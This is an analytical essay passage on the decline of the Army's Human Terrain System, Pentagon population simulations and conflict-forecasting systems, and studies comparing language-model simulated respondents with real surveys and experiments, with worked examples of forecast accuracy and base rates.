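Ben Connable, the Marine officer who wanted the military to train its own people in culture, had predicted that HTS would do lasting damage (Connable, 2009). He granted that American forces had been nearly helpless on cultural questions from 2001 to 2003, but thought the military already had the right specialists and only needed more of them. Foreign area officers, for example, learn a region's language, live there and earn a graduate degree in regional studies. Civil affairs officers advise commanders on local politics and economics, and psychological operations soldiers interview residents.

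HTS spent heavily to hire people with these backgrounds for its teams. "If HTS can find these qualified officers, why can't the U.S. military services?" Connable asked. He was not impressed by the successes on the program's website, which included a volleyball net that helped build rapport with villagers. Marine and Army units had been doing such things for years without social scientists.

His most serious charge was that HTS had "sapped the attention or financing from nearly every cultural program in the military." The Army and the Marine Corps had each set up a culture training center by 2005, and both centers still depended on contractors and unsteady budgets. In mid-2008 the Marine center had four active Marines, two federal employees and 39 contractors. He also thought the teams gave staff officers an excuse not to learn about culture themselves.

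Connable had led the Marine Corps's own cultural intelligence program, so he knew the subject well but was also defending a competitor for the same money. He showed that the centers were underfunded while HTS had plenty of money, but not that HTS had taken money from them. His alternative was also too slow for a brigade commander in 2007. By his own count, the Marine Corps had fewer than 20 active Middle East specialists in 2003, and about half were too senior to serve in a unit or held jobs that kept them from deploying. More specialists would have needed years to finish graduate school.

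The closing of HTS was a rough test of his charge. If HTS had been the main reason the culture centers were short of money, they should have done better once it was gone, but most of them disappeared. Henk and Abbe (2024) report in *Restoring Priority on Cultural Skill Sets for Modern Military Professionals* that only the Air Force's center was left by 2024. HTS may well have taken money from the centers, but they depended more on the generals' interest, which faded as the wars wound down.

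Henk and Abbe count this as the third time in 75 years that the American military had built up cultural skills and then let them lapse. Language teaching and regional expertise survived better because, unlike the culture centers, they already had established schools and influential supporters in the Pentagon. The culture centers also started without tests to show whether their students had learned anything, and the Marine and Air Force centers had only preliminary results when that work ended. Like HTS, the centers had to ask for money without being able to prove what their work achieved.

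### The successor

The Army kept a remnant of HTS at Fort Leavenworth under the name Global Cultural Knowledge Network. The network answers units' questions about foreign societies but does not send staff to war zones. Sims lists a staff of six, three of them social scientists. An intelligence officer at the command called it a "nucleus" that could grow if the Army needed it.

In March 2016, Vanden Brook (2016) presented the network as a scandal in the USA Today article *Army Set to Expand Program (HTS) it Claims it Killed*, writing that the Army had misled Congress and taxpayers. An unnamed defense official told him that HTS was still a "program of record," which made it eligible for funding for years to come. The network had nine staff and a budget of about $1.2 million a year, less than 1 percent of what HTS spent in 2010.

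The newspaper also obtained internal memos, parts of which appear in the copy of the article on RallyPoint, a social network for service members. One memo was written to prepare staff for "Evil People Questions," such as "Smells like HTS?" In the same memo, staff were asked to show how the Army's experts were better than "any number of sites that I can Google." An adviser wanted to move Hunter from opposition to neutrality. Hunter concluded that the Army had reinvented HTS under another name.

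Davies replied that the trade publication Inside Defense had reported on the network in July 2015, so the Army could hardly have been hiding it. He was right about that and about the difference between a small research office and a program that puts civilians on patrol. But the Army had told the public that HTS was over, while a Defense Department official still called it a program of record. The Army could have avoided the trouble by announcing in 2014 what it was closing and keeping. The question about Google was also good, because an office with no one in the field depends largely on what others have already written.

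### Minerva and the Army in 2026

The Pentagon also funded social science through the Minerva Research Initiative, which Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, started in 2008. It gave grants to university researchers to study subjects that mattered to national security. The researchers did not join brigades, and they could publish their results. Some anthropologists distrusted any Pentagon money, but Minerva avoided the worst problems of HTS because its researchers did not report to a commander who was fighting the people they studied.

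In March 2025 the Defense Department announced that it was scrapping its social science research, including Minerva. The department canceled 91 studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year, about a fifth of what HTS had spent in 2010. It wanted to spend the money on technology for future battlefields. Ed Liebow of the anthropological association had said when HTS closed that research could properly inform planning long before a battle, and Minerva was the Pentagon's main program for that kind of research.

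In October 2025 the Army also merged the Training and Doctrine Command, the parent of HTS and then of the knowledge network, into a new Transformation and Training Command. It is unclear whether the network kept its six social scientists, who were already very few for an army that might have to fight almost anywhere. Sims had argued in 2015 that the Army still needed a residual capability for such research.

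An Army brigade fighting among civilians in 2026 would still have interpreters, an intelligence staff, civil affairs soldiers and perhaps a foreign area officer who knew the region. But if its commander wanted social scientists to ask residents what they thought, the Army would have to recruit and train a team from scratch, as it did in 2006.

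## Population models tested against later events

While HTS sent people to ask Iraqis and Afghans what they thought, other Pentagon offices paid for simulations to estimate those views without interpreters or convoys. A model should be easier to judge than a team's advice, because its users can record its forecasts and compare them with later events. However, the builders of one of the Army's main simulations doubted that anyone could test a model of a whole society this way. Some forecasting systems have published scores, but a high score may come from predicting events that were likely to happen anyway.

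### Simulations built alongside the teams

From 2007 to 2009, the Office of the Secretary of Defense ran a war game on irregular warfare that joined several prototype simulations. Lee (2011), in *Sensitivity analysis of a cognitive architecture for the cultural geography model*, reports that the game produced no insights that could guide decisions. It was meant to cover so much politics and economics that the errors became too large.

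In *Understanding Human Dynamics* (2009), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, described many separate databases on foreign populations, most of them incomplete, neglected or unable to exchange data. The board also found "no standards or metrics for model validation." Validation means testing whether a model's output matches the real people or events it represents.

Field reports were hard to turn into numbers. *Reality Mining for Population-Centric Computational Counterinsurgency*, an essay on the website The Disorder of Things, describes a team that searched intelligence reports from Afghanistan for facts about the population that it could track over time. The team found scattered notes about elders and villages among accounts of gun battles, but the notes were too inconsistent to plot. The most reliable series it could find was the weekly price of fruit in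 Jalalabad.

Some officers hoped to reuse software they already had. The Joint Non-Kinetic Effects Model, or JNEM, trained division and corps staffs by simulating a population whose mood changed in response to their orders. In the monograph *Converting the JNEM training aid to a forecasting tool*, Ripley, an Army major, considered using it for prediction. Prediction is much harder than training because a commander who relies on a forecast needs it to be right, while trainees can learn to think about civilians from a simulated town that reacts plausibly.

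### The Cultural Geography model, step by step

The Training and Doctrine Command, which ran HTS, also had an analysis center in Monterey, California, that built the Cultural Geography model. This is an agent-based model, a program that simulates many individuals who follow rules and affect one another. Hudak, Baez and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural Modeling Support to Pakistan-Afghanistan (PAKAF) Strategic Multi-Layer Assessment (SMA)*, applied it to six districts of Helmand province. Lee reused much of their data in his thesis a year later and explained how the model worked.

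With advice from anthropologists, the modelers first divided the 600,000 people of the six districts into types by family status, tribe, age, politics, and whether they lived in the country or in town. These categories allow 108 combinations, and Lee simulated 62 of them. One type was an unemployed young man from a passive tribe who lived in the country and supported the Taliban. The modelers labeled two tribes, the Noorzai and the Ishaqzai, "Marginalized / Violent," so a simulated Noorzai farmer began with the opinions that experts had assigned to people of that description.

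Each type held 13 beliefs, on matters such as corruption, freedom of movement and the legitimacy of the government. Experts supplied the starting values. For example, if they described the security forces as legitimate in 4 of 10 entries for a type, that belief started at 40 percent.

Then the program ran through a script of events. Lee's scenario took its events from a list of 62, including police extorting money at a checkpoint, coalition soldiers searching a house and an irrigation project failing. Academics, Afghan citizens and American military staff had estimated in questionnaires how much each event would change people's beliefs. A table of probabilities converted the beliefs into positions on six issues, such as whether security was adequate. The simulated people also looked for electricity and passed news to neighbors who resembled them.

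To decide what a person would do next, the program scored competing motives and picked one at random, giving better odds to the stronger motive. A setting called temperature controlled how much better. With two motives that score a and b, and a temperature of T, the chance of choosing the first is:

chance = e^(a/T) ÷ (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

If the scores are 0.7 and 0.3, the program chooses the stronger motive 98 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 51 percent of the time at a temperature of 10.

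Lee varied nine such settings in 35 combinations and ran each combination 30 times. The simulated population's positions on the six issues changed by less than 1 percent. The temperature setting had the largest influence, but a survey in Helmand could not have measured it. Because the effect was small, a wrong guess about temperature would do little damage. But the Army had added this module to make simulated civilians think more realistically, and it had little effect on their positions.

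The module also gave civilians no motive of self-protection, although soldiers and other armed actors in the model had one. Civilians had only a need for services and a wish to behave like their neighbors. Ryan Evans, the HTS member who interviewed people in the Helmand district of Babaji, had concluded that their behavior depended mainly on who they thought was in control. If he was right, the model omitted the main influence on how civilians there behaved.

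Lee called his work a step toward validation, and it was useful, but he compared the model only with itself under different settings. A real test would have compared its output with a later opinion poll in the same districts. Fricker and Jones (2012), in *Using Survey Data to (Help) Parameterize Human Terrain Models*, proposed setting some of the model's values from surveys. This would have been better than relying on experts alone, but a survey used to build a model can't also test it. The model would still need an out-of-sample test, which uses people or events that the builders did not draw on.

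Hudak and colleagues reported that the use of force by either side would worsen every group's view of security. This finding is very plausible, and a commander should probably have believed it. But when experts estimate the effect of each event before the model runs, such a result mostly repeats their estimates.

### Athena and the Taliban

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a more ambitious simulation for the Army. *Athena in 2013 and Beyond* (Chamberlain and Duquette, 2013) describes a program that ran on a laptop and simulated a country week by week for up to three years. Duquette had earlier led the software work on JNEM.

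An analyst using Athena divided a country into "neighborhoods," which could be as large as provinces, and filled them with groups of civilians. The analyst also added actors such as a government, an insurgent movement and the US military, each with money, troops and a list of tactics in order of priority. Every week, each actor carried out as many tactics as its money and troops allowed.

Civilians reacted according to rules that experts had approved. Each group's satisfaction with four basic concerns, including physical safety, ran from −100 to +100, and an event moved it some fraction of the way toward one of those limits. For a group at +20, a good event that moved it a tenth of the way to +100 would raise it 8 points to +28, while a bad event that moved it a tenth of the way to −100 would lower it 12 points to +8. The satisfaction of the group's friends then moved slightly in the same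 direction, and that of its enemies moved in the opposite direction.

Satisfaction affected support, which together with armed force determined who controlled each neighborhood. By default, an actor needed at least half the influence there to take control. The actor in control got the credit or blame for whatever happened next.

Some of Athena's results came almost directly from the analyst. To simulate a propaganda broadcast, the analyst entered how much it would change attitudes if everything went perfectly. Athena then adjusted that number for how many people were listening and how well the message fitted their beliefs. The program could help an analyst keep track of complicated assumptions, but it contained no independent evidence about whether Afghans would believe a broadcast.

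Chamberlain and Duquette wrote that validating the entire model was "not feasible in the near future," because the phenomena were too poorly understood and too closely connected. They hoped at most for credibility, but a commander may find a model credible because its results match what he already believes.

In 2018 the Army used Athena to study how the war in Afghanistan might end. *SMA/CENTCOM Afghanistan Project Phase II Insights* (2018), by TRADOC G27, the modeling branch of the Training and Doctrine Command, divided the country into 13 neighborhoods and ran each scenario for 52 weeks. If the government handed power to regional leaders, it controlled 7 neighborhoods with 37 percent of the population. If those leaders then acted only for themselves, the government controlled 3 neighborhoods with 26 percent. A truce alone changed very little, but a truce in which two-thirds of the Taliban's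 fighters laid down their arms gave the government 11 neighborhoods with 91 percent of the population.

A government can be expected to do better after most of its enemies go home. The study's other main finding was bolder. It concluded that the Taliban could control large areas only "under very specific conditions." Across all the scenarios, they took only one neighborhood and held it for 14 weeks. The modelers noted that this roughly matched official figures, which put 13 of 407 districts under Taliban control.

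Less than three years later, in August 2021, the Taliban took Kabul and nearly all of the country. The study explored scenarios for a negotiated settlement and made no dated forecast, so this doesn't refute it. It also did not simulate an American withdrawal. If the withdrawal counts as one of those very specific conditions, as a defender could argue, it is hard to see what event could have proved the finding wrong. Officers who took the finding as reassurance about the Taliban would have been badly misled.

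The 2013 version of Athena would have been poorly suited to modeling the events of 2021 in any case. It did not simulate full battles between armies, and its builders listed defection, corruption and coercion among the subjects they still had to add. Many Afghan soldiers in 2021 surrendered or went home without fighting. The agreement with official figures was also weak evidence, because it concerned the situation in 2018, which the modelers already knew.

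The Strategic Multilayer Assessment, the Pentagon effort that included the Athena study, also used a simpler method. According to its slides (2018), the contractor NSI checked Afghanistan against a list of 135 signs of national health and judged that the country was "muddling along," with many ways to get worse and few to get better. This was closer to the truth than Athena's finding, but too vague to count as much of a success. The experts the project consulted included two from the Global Cultural Knowledge Network, the small office that had replaced HTS.

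### Testing the methods in artificial worlds

When a model gets a real country wrong, the modeler can always blame the data, and nobody can look up the true causes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to get around this problem. DARPA's *Ground Truth* page explains that little was known about whether social science methods found real causes or only correlations. The agency therefore paid four teams to build artificial societies with known rules and asked other teams to study those societies as outsiders.

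The four worlds simulated city life, a financial system, a disaster and a conflict between states. Teams led by the University of Chicago and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory could collect data in them and run experiments. They then had to explain what caused what, predict what would happen and prescribe actions that would reach a given goal. They did this three times, and the complexity of the worlds changed between rounds.

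The scores come from *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022). The averages in the table are simple means of the two teams' published results. The last two rows leave out the simulation of conflict between states because a fault in it made the answers impossible to grade.

| Measure | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the real causal links that the team found | 0% | 12% | 27% |
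| Share of the links the team reported that were real | 0% | 18% | 43% |
| Share of predictions within the acceptable range | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Share of prescriptions within the acceptable range | 25% | 65% | 100% |

The teams missed most of the causes in the artificial world, and most of the causes they reported did not exist. They were good researchers, and they could experiment far more freely than anyone can in Kandahar. A modeler who claims to have worked out why a real province is violent should have to explain why the same kind of method failed on an easier problem. The methods might do better in the real world, where researchers can draw on what is already known about people, whereas the rules of an artificial world may be rather arbitrary.

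More data did not reliably help. A third team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, applied its methods first to the data the other two had collected and then to everything the simulations had produced. With all the data, the share of causal links it found in the disaster world rose from between 14 and 16 percent to 26 percent. In the financial world, the share fell from between 3 and 5 percent to 2 percent. Across the program, Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that the amount of data explained which teams did well, although they had too few cases to rule out a modest benefit.

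The prescriptions were much better than the predictions. In the second round of the city world, only 4 percent of the Johns Hopkins team's predictions were within range, but all of its prescriptions were acceptable. The two tests had different questions and ranges, so the prescriptions may have been easier. Still, it is possible to give good advice without understanding much, as the HTS member did who told soldiers to leave an irrigation system alone, which did not require a theory of the insurgency.

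*Does big data serve policy?* (2022), the Chicago team's account of the program, answers "Not without context." The team found that a mixture of methods could uncover structure that no single method could. It also concluded, in what seems a fair reading of the scores, that such research would have to accept more failure and uncertainty than its institutions now support.

### González's objection and a modeler's defense

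Roberto González, the anthropologist who had called HTS a propaganda tool, did not think better scores would solve the problem. According to *(In)human Terrain*, a summary of his argument on the website Geographical Imaginations, the Pentagon increasingly preferred data to social scientists because it wanted to replace ground troops with air strikes. In *Seeing into hearts and minds*, González (2015) called the result "computational counterinsurgency" and examined its links to predictive policing, the police use of software to forecast crime.

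This objection applies even if the models are accurate. An army that can forecast unrest from a distance may have less reason to talk to anyone, and an accurate forecast could make it easier to use force. He was right that the methods could spread, since a program that estimates where Afghans will riot could do the same for Americans. But the Cultural Geography model and Athena fit his account poorly. Like HTS, both relied on human experts, and Army analysts used them to compare plans, not to choose targets.

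Barry Silverman, the University of Pennsylvania professor who had wanted human terrain data for his simulations, defended this kind of work in 2020, although not in reply to González. In *StateSim*, Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020) looked back on almost 20 years of simulating leaders and their followers. They agreed that statistical forecasts are "black boxes" that cannot explain why a country is unstable. Users could inspect the motives and values of their simulated agents, so a planner could try diplomacy or aid in the simulation and see what followed. The article opens with Sun Tzu's advice to defeat the enemy without fighting.

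Being able to inspect a rule helps, because an Afghan reader could identify it as wrong, but it doesn't make the rule right. In one test, the researchers compared how a simulated Thai prime minister and the real one treated a rebel group in 2004. They found the two so similar that they were "left with the hypothesis that they were identical." That conclusion is too strong, because a close match over one episode shows only that the simulation could reproduce that episode, and many different rules might have done so.

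### What 88 percent accuracy meant

Silverman's team also took part in a much larger test. DARPA's Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, or ICEWS, collected news reports of who did what to whom and used them to forecast coups, rebellions and other crises. It eventually covered 177 countries with a combination of statistical models. According to Silverman and colleagues, many of its forecasts were more than 90 percent accurate in DARPA's trials.

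For their part of the program, the researchers simulated Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. They trained the simulations on data from 2002 and 2003, and a DARPA contractor then ran them for every quarter from 2004 to 2006. The simulations predicted whether each of five kinds of event would occur in each country and quarter, which gave 240 predictions. Of these, 88 percent were correct (accuracy). The simulations predicted 84 percent of the events that occurred (recall), and 68 percent of the events they predicted did occur (precision).

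These three figures are consistent with a record of about 51 events, of which the model caught 43 and missed 8. It also raised 20 false alarms among the 189 cases without an event. A forecaster who answered "no" every time would have been right in those 189 cases out of 240, or 79 percent. StateSim caught most of the events, which such a forecaster would have missed, but its 88 percent accuracy was only 9 points higher.

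There are two other reasons for caution. The predictions were made after the events, and the experts who described the four countries probably knew how 2004 to 2006 had turned out. That knowledge could have influenced their descriptions even if the team used no later data. Rebellions also tend to last. Sri Lanka had been fighting one since the 1980s, so predicting that each quarter would resemble the one before would have scored well there. Silverman and colleagues compared their result with a coin toss, which is far easier to beat than that simple prediction.

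### Old wars and new ones

The simplest serious baseline for any conflict model is a forecast that next month will be like last month. In a hypothetical set of 100 districts, 20 were violent last month. This month, 18 of those are violent again, 2 have calmed down, and 2 others have become violent for the first time. The baseline forecast is right for 96 of the 100 districts, but it misses both new outbreaks and can never predict one, because it assumes that nothing changes.

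Another model might make the same forecast but add warnings for four quiet districts, one of which becomes violent. It would correctly predict half of the new outbreaks, but its three false warnings would outweigh its one success, so it would get only 94 districts right and rank below the simple forecast. A commander would probably still prefer this model, because he already knows where the fighting is. To test whether a system gives early warning, evaluators have to score the quiet districts separately.

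EMBERS, an American system from the 2010s, tried to forecast individual protests in Latin America. A team led from Virginia Tech ran it for the research agency of the US intelligence community. It scanned tweets, blogs and news for signs of unrest and automatically issued alerts that gave the date and place of a protest, the kind of people who would take part and their reason. Analysts outside the team then graded the alerts against newspaper reports. This was a much stricter test than predicting past events, although it could not count protests that no newspaper covered. Protests are also so frequent in large Latin American cities that a forecaster could get many right by repeating the previous month's dates.

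ViEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict. It publishes new forecasts every month, up to three years ahead, so anyone can check them afterward. It has also held competitions in which outside teams forecast future months. In the first, teams forecast how violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. Asking for the change was a good idea because teams got no credit for merely predicting that a long war would continue. The organizers found that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry. In a later competition, teams gave probabilities for a range of possible death tolls, and the organizers compared the entries with simple forecasts that reused recent death tolls.

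Competitions like these can show which method predicts deaths best. They do not test whether a model accurately represents what civilians want, because a system could do well in all of them without modeling civilians.

### Why most riot alarms are false

Even a model that is good at finding new outbreaks will raise many false alarms if outbreaks are rare. The base rate is how often an event happens in the cases under study. If 20 of 1,000 district-weeks have riots, where a district-week is one district watched for one week, the base rate is 2 percent.

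Suppose a model catches 80 percent of the riots and wrongly flags 5 percent of the quiet weeks. It catches 16 of the 20 riots. But there are 980 quiet weeks, and 5 percent of them is 49. The model therefore raises 65 alarms, and 16 of them are right:

16 ÷ (16 + 49) = 0.25

About one alarm in four is followed by a riot. The model sounds better than this because it raises an alarm in 80 percent of weeks with a riot and only 5 percent of quiet weeks, but an officer who has just received an alarm doesn't know which kind of week it is. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the model's usefulness, because the model is right in 94.7 percent of weeks, while someone who never predicts a riot is right in 98 percent.

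StateSim reached 68 percent precision in large part because about one in five of its cases contained an event. If a model with the same error rates had to predict the riots in this example, only about one in seven of its alarms would be correct. A score from a set of troubled countries is therefore a poor guide to how a system would do in mostly peaceful districts.

Alarms that are right one time in four can still be useful. An officer who picked weeks at random would find a riot in one of 50, so the alarms make him about 12 times more likely to pick a week with a riot. Whether that is good enough depends on how he responds. If he sends medics or asks a local mediator to visit, he can tolerate three unnecessary trips out of every four. If he arrests the likely leaders, three out of every four rounds of arrests will happen where there was not going to be a riot, and they may give people there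 a reason to start one.

For half of its alarms to be right while it still catches 16 riots, the model would have to cut its false alarms by two-thirds. It could then wrongly flag only 16 quiet weeks, or 1.6 percent of them. A user can usually reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the model will then miss more riots.

### When acting on a forecast spoils the score

So far the example has assumed that nobody acts on the alarms. If officials act on all 65 and prevent half of the 16 riots, only eight alarms come true, and precision drops from 25 percent to 12 percent. Anyone who looks only at precision will think the model has got worse, even though its forecasts were as good as before and helped officials prevent eight riots.

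A harsh response can instead make the forecasts look more accurate. If soldiers provoke riots in 10 of the 49 quiet weeks and prevent none, then 26 of the 65 alarms come true, and precision rises to 40 percent. Predictive policing has a milder version of this problem. When police send more officers to a neighborhood because of a forecast, those officers record more crimes there, and the records then seem to confirm the forecast.

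This problem can also affect the next version of the model. If its builders retrain it on data from weeks when officials prevented riots, it will learn to treat the warning signs as harmless. It will then stop issuing warnings for those districts, and officials may withdraw the help that was keeping the districts calm.

A model's owners can avoid some of this by sealing its forecasts for a trial period and opening them only after the events. This gives a clean measure of the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether acting on the alarms does any good. To learn that, officials would have to choose at random which alarms to respond to, much as the Army could have chosen at random which of the waiting brigades received a Human Terrain Team. If 65 alarms included only 16 real riots, each half of the trial would contain about eight, so the trial would have to run for many months to detect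 any effect that wasn't very large. Officials would also have to ignore some warnings they believed. This is easier to justify while they don't know whether their response prevents riots or causes them, and easiest when they have too few mediators to answer every alarm.

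## Language-model populations compared with real people

The builders of the Cultural Geography model had to ask experts what each type of Helmand resident believed. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, can produce such opinions without an expert because its training text includes the written opinions of so many people. Since 2023, researchers have often compared these opinions with real surveys and experiments. The best models now predict American opinion about as well as a small poll. They do worse on most other populations, and no published study seems to have tested them on civilians living through a war.

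### Building a simulated population

A simulated respondent is a language model told to answer or act as a person who fits a given description. Researchers usually start from a census or survey, which shows how many people in a country are, for example, rural women over 60 with no schooling. They write a short description of each simulated person, give it to the model with a question, and record the answer. They repeat this for hundreds of descriptions, in the same proportions as the real population, and add up the answers as a pollster would.

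Researchers can also skip the descriptions and ask the model what percentage of Kenyans would choose each answer. This is cheaper and seems to work about as well. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging the answers of sixteen simulated individuals did not consistently improve on asking for the percentages.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, can add real people's answers to a model's training. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to fine-tune a model. In studies left out of its training, fine-tuning brought the model's predictions 26 percent closer to the real spread of answers.

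A digital twin is a copy of one real person. Researchers give the model that person's interview or earlier answers and have it answer new questions as the person would.

Other simulations let many agents talk to each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known simulated town of 25 residents. The program records everything each resident experiences and says, retrieves the relevant parts, has the model draw conclusions from them now and then, and plans what the resident does next. The residents formed relationships, spread news and organized group activities. A town like this is harder to check than a simulated poll, because one resident's implausible remark goes into the other residents' memories.

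### An average, a spread and a person

Suppose the ten residents of a village rate the local police from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent). Five answer 1 and five answer 5, so the average is 3. A simulation in which all ten answer 3 gets the average right but misses how divided the village is. Another simulation might swap the two groups' answers, which would match the average and the spread but get every resident's answer wrong.

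An officer who wants to know whether a new police post will cause trouble needs to know how much residents' opinions of it vary. To decide which elder to approach about it, he needs accurate predictions about individual elders. Many published scores measure only how well a model matches the average answer or the overall share of people giving each answer.

### Backstories and interviews

In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues popularized simulated survey respondents by giving a language model the backstories of Americans. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), the simulated answers came close to those of the matching groups, but only for some surveys and groups.

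In a more ambitious study a year later, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made language-model copies of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews about their lives. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the people and their copies answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. They also took a personality test, played five economic games and took part in five experiments.

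People don't always give the same answers twice, so the participants did everything again two weeks later. On the opinion survey, the copies matched the participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own. For example, if a woman repeats 80 percent of her answers and her copy correctly predicts 68 percent of her answers, the copy's score is 68 ÷ 80, or 85 percent.

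The two-hour interviews account for only a small part of the score. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives later figures for the same study of 83 percent with the interview and 74 percent when the model knew only demographic facts such as age and sex, a difference of 9 points. On the economic games, in which people make choices instead of stating opinions, the score was only 66 percent.

### Nineteen new studies of digital twins

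Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used digital twins of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm.

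For each outcome, the researchers measured how far each twin's answer was from the real person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
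|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The score of 0.748 is only 0.119 higher than the 0.629 that random answers get. Giving the model the 500 answers made it barely more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts. The answers did help it rank people, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, also concluded that richer descriptions do not make a model faithful to individuals.

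Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A model's copy of a person scores well on that measure even if the model only predicts that most people trust their doctor and few approve of tax fraud, so a high correlation is weak evidence that the model can tell one person from another.

The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their averages were off by about as much as one would expect from asking only ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better. Today's models are about a year newer and may improve on these results, but they would have to be a lot better before anyone used them to predict what a particular elder thinks.

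### How many people is a model worth?

Bang and colleagues tested current models and found a helpful way to express the results. They asked how many randomly chosen people a pollster would have to interview to be as accurate as the model:

worth = V ÷ G

V measures how much individual answers vary within the population, and G is the model's average squared error. A random poll of r people has an average squared error of V ÷ r, so the model is as accurate as that poll when G equals V ÷ r.

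Sixteen models predicted the answers to 961 questions from seven survey programs as accurately as random polls of between 6 and 23 respondents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, but its equivalent poll size depended heavily on whose opinions it was predicting. The right-hand column of the table shows the typical error of a random poll of each size on a question that splits 60 to 40.

| Public | Claude Fable 5.2's worth | Typical error of such a poll |
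|---|---|---|
| United States (OpinionQA) | 79 people | 6 points |
| Europe (European Social Survey) | 45 people | 7 points |
| Africa (Afrobarometer) | 17 people | 12 points |
| Latin America (Latinobarómetro) | 17 people | 12 points |

Afrobarometer interviews 1,200 to 2,400 people in each country, according to *SimBench* (2025), which supplied the questions. The best model therefore replaces about 1 percent of a national sample. Small open models, which run on one or two consumer graphics cards, were worth only 5 or 6 people on the same questions. But the scores are rising. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was worth 10 people on Afrobarometer, and its successor, GPT-6.1-sol, was worth 16.

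These figures may overstate the models' accuracy, because some of the published results could have been in their training data. On the General Social Survey, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people, which is suspiciously high. The researchers therefore also tested the models on 250 questions from polls that began after every model's training had ended. The models were worth 7 to 49 people on these questions, but most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do best.

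Asking several models is not a reliable way to catch errors. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time. All sixteen models together provided as much information as 25 people, barely more than the best model alone.

Real answers helped far more. Asked about a group such as young voters, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 27 members of that group. When the researchers showed it the real result for the whole population, its worth jumped to 163, although that result alone was worth only 15. So a modest real survey combined with a good model could be very useful. If n people answer a survey and the model is worth r people, the best simple combination is:

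estimate = (n × survey result + r × model's prediction) ÷ (n + r)

If 60 percent of 100 randomly chosen residents say they trust the police, and a model predicts 40 percent, the combined estimate is 57 percent when the prediction counts as much as 17 more interviews.

### Predicting what changes people's minds

Commanders care more about how people will react to a raid, a curfew or a new road than about what they think today. The best evidence on whether models can predict such reactions comes from comparing them with experiments, in which researchers treat randomly assigned groups differently and measure how their responses differ.

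In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 survey experiments on 119,330 Americans, with 469 effects. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer as a representative sample of Americans would in each version of an experiment. Its predictions matched the real effects about as well as pooled human forecasts did. A 2024 draft of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), put the correlation between predicted and real effects at 0.85. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training ended, so memory can't explain the result.

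This is a real success, but the model consistently overestimated the effects. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too large. Such a model would help someone choose the best message but badly mislead them about whether any was worth the cost. The correlation was also lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

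Field experiments measure what people do, whereas survey experiments measure what they say after reading something. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested a model on 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The model predicted 78 percent of the outcomes correctly but had trouble with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which reviews this work, adds that the predictions were worse for non-Western settings. These weak areas cover almost everything a brigade in Khost would have asked about.

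Models also do worse when an effect depends on circumstances. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Food aid, for example, might win support where the government is in control but get people killed where insurgents are in control. A model that predicts only the average effect of aid would miss the difference.

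*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested language models against trials in Sweden and rural Ghana of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. Models without data from the trials misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and even direction. Fine-tuning models on a pilot, an early part of the human data, corrected the vaccination rates almost completely. However, the predicted effects repeated those in the pilot and were no better than forecasts made without any model.

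A general could easily miss this kind of failure, because he would naturally trust a simulated population whose vaccination rate matched the real one to predict the effect of a new campaign. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against this inference in its title.

### Looking for tests on people in or near war

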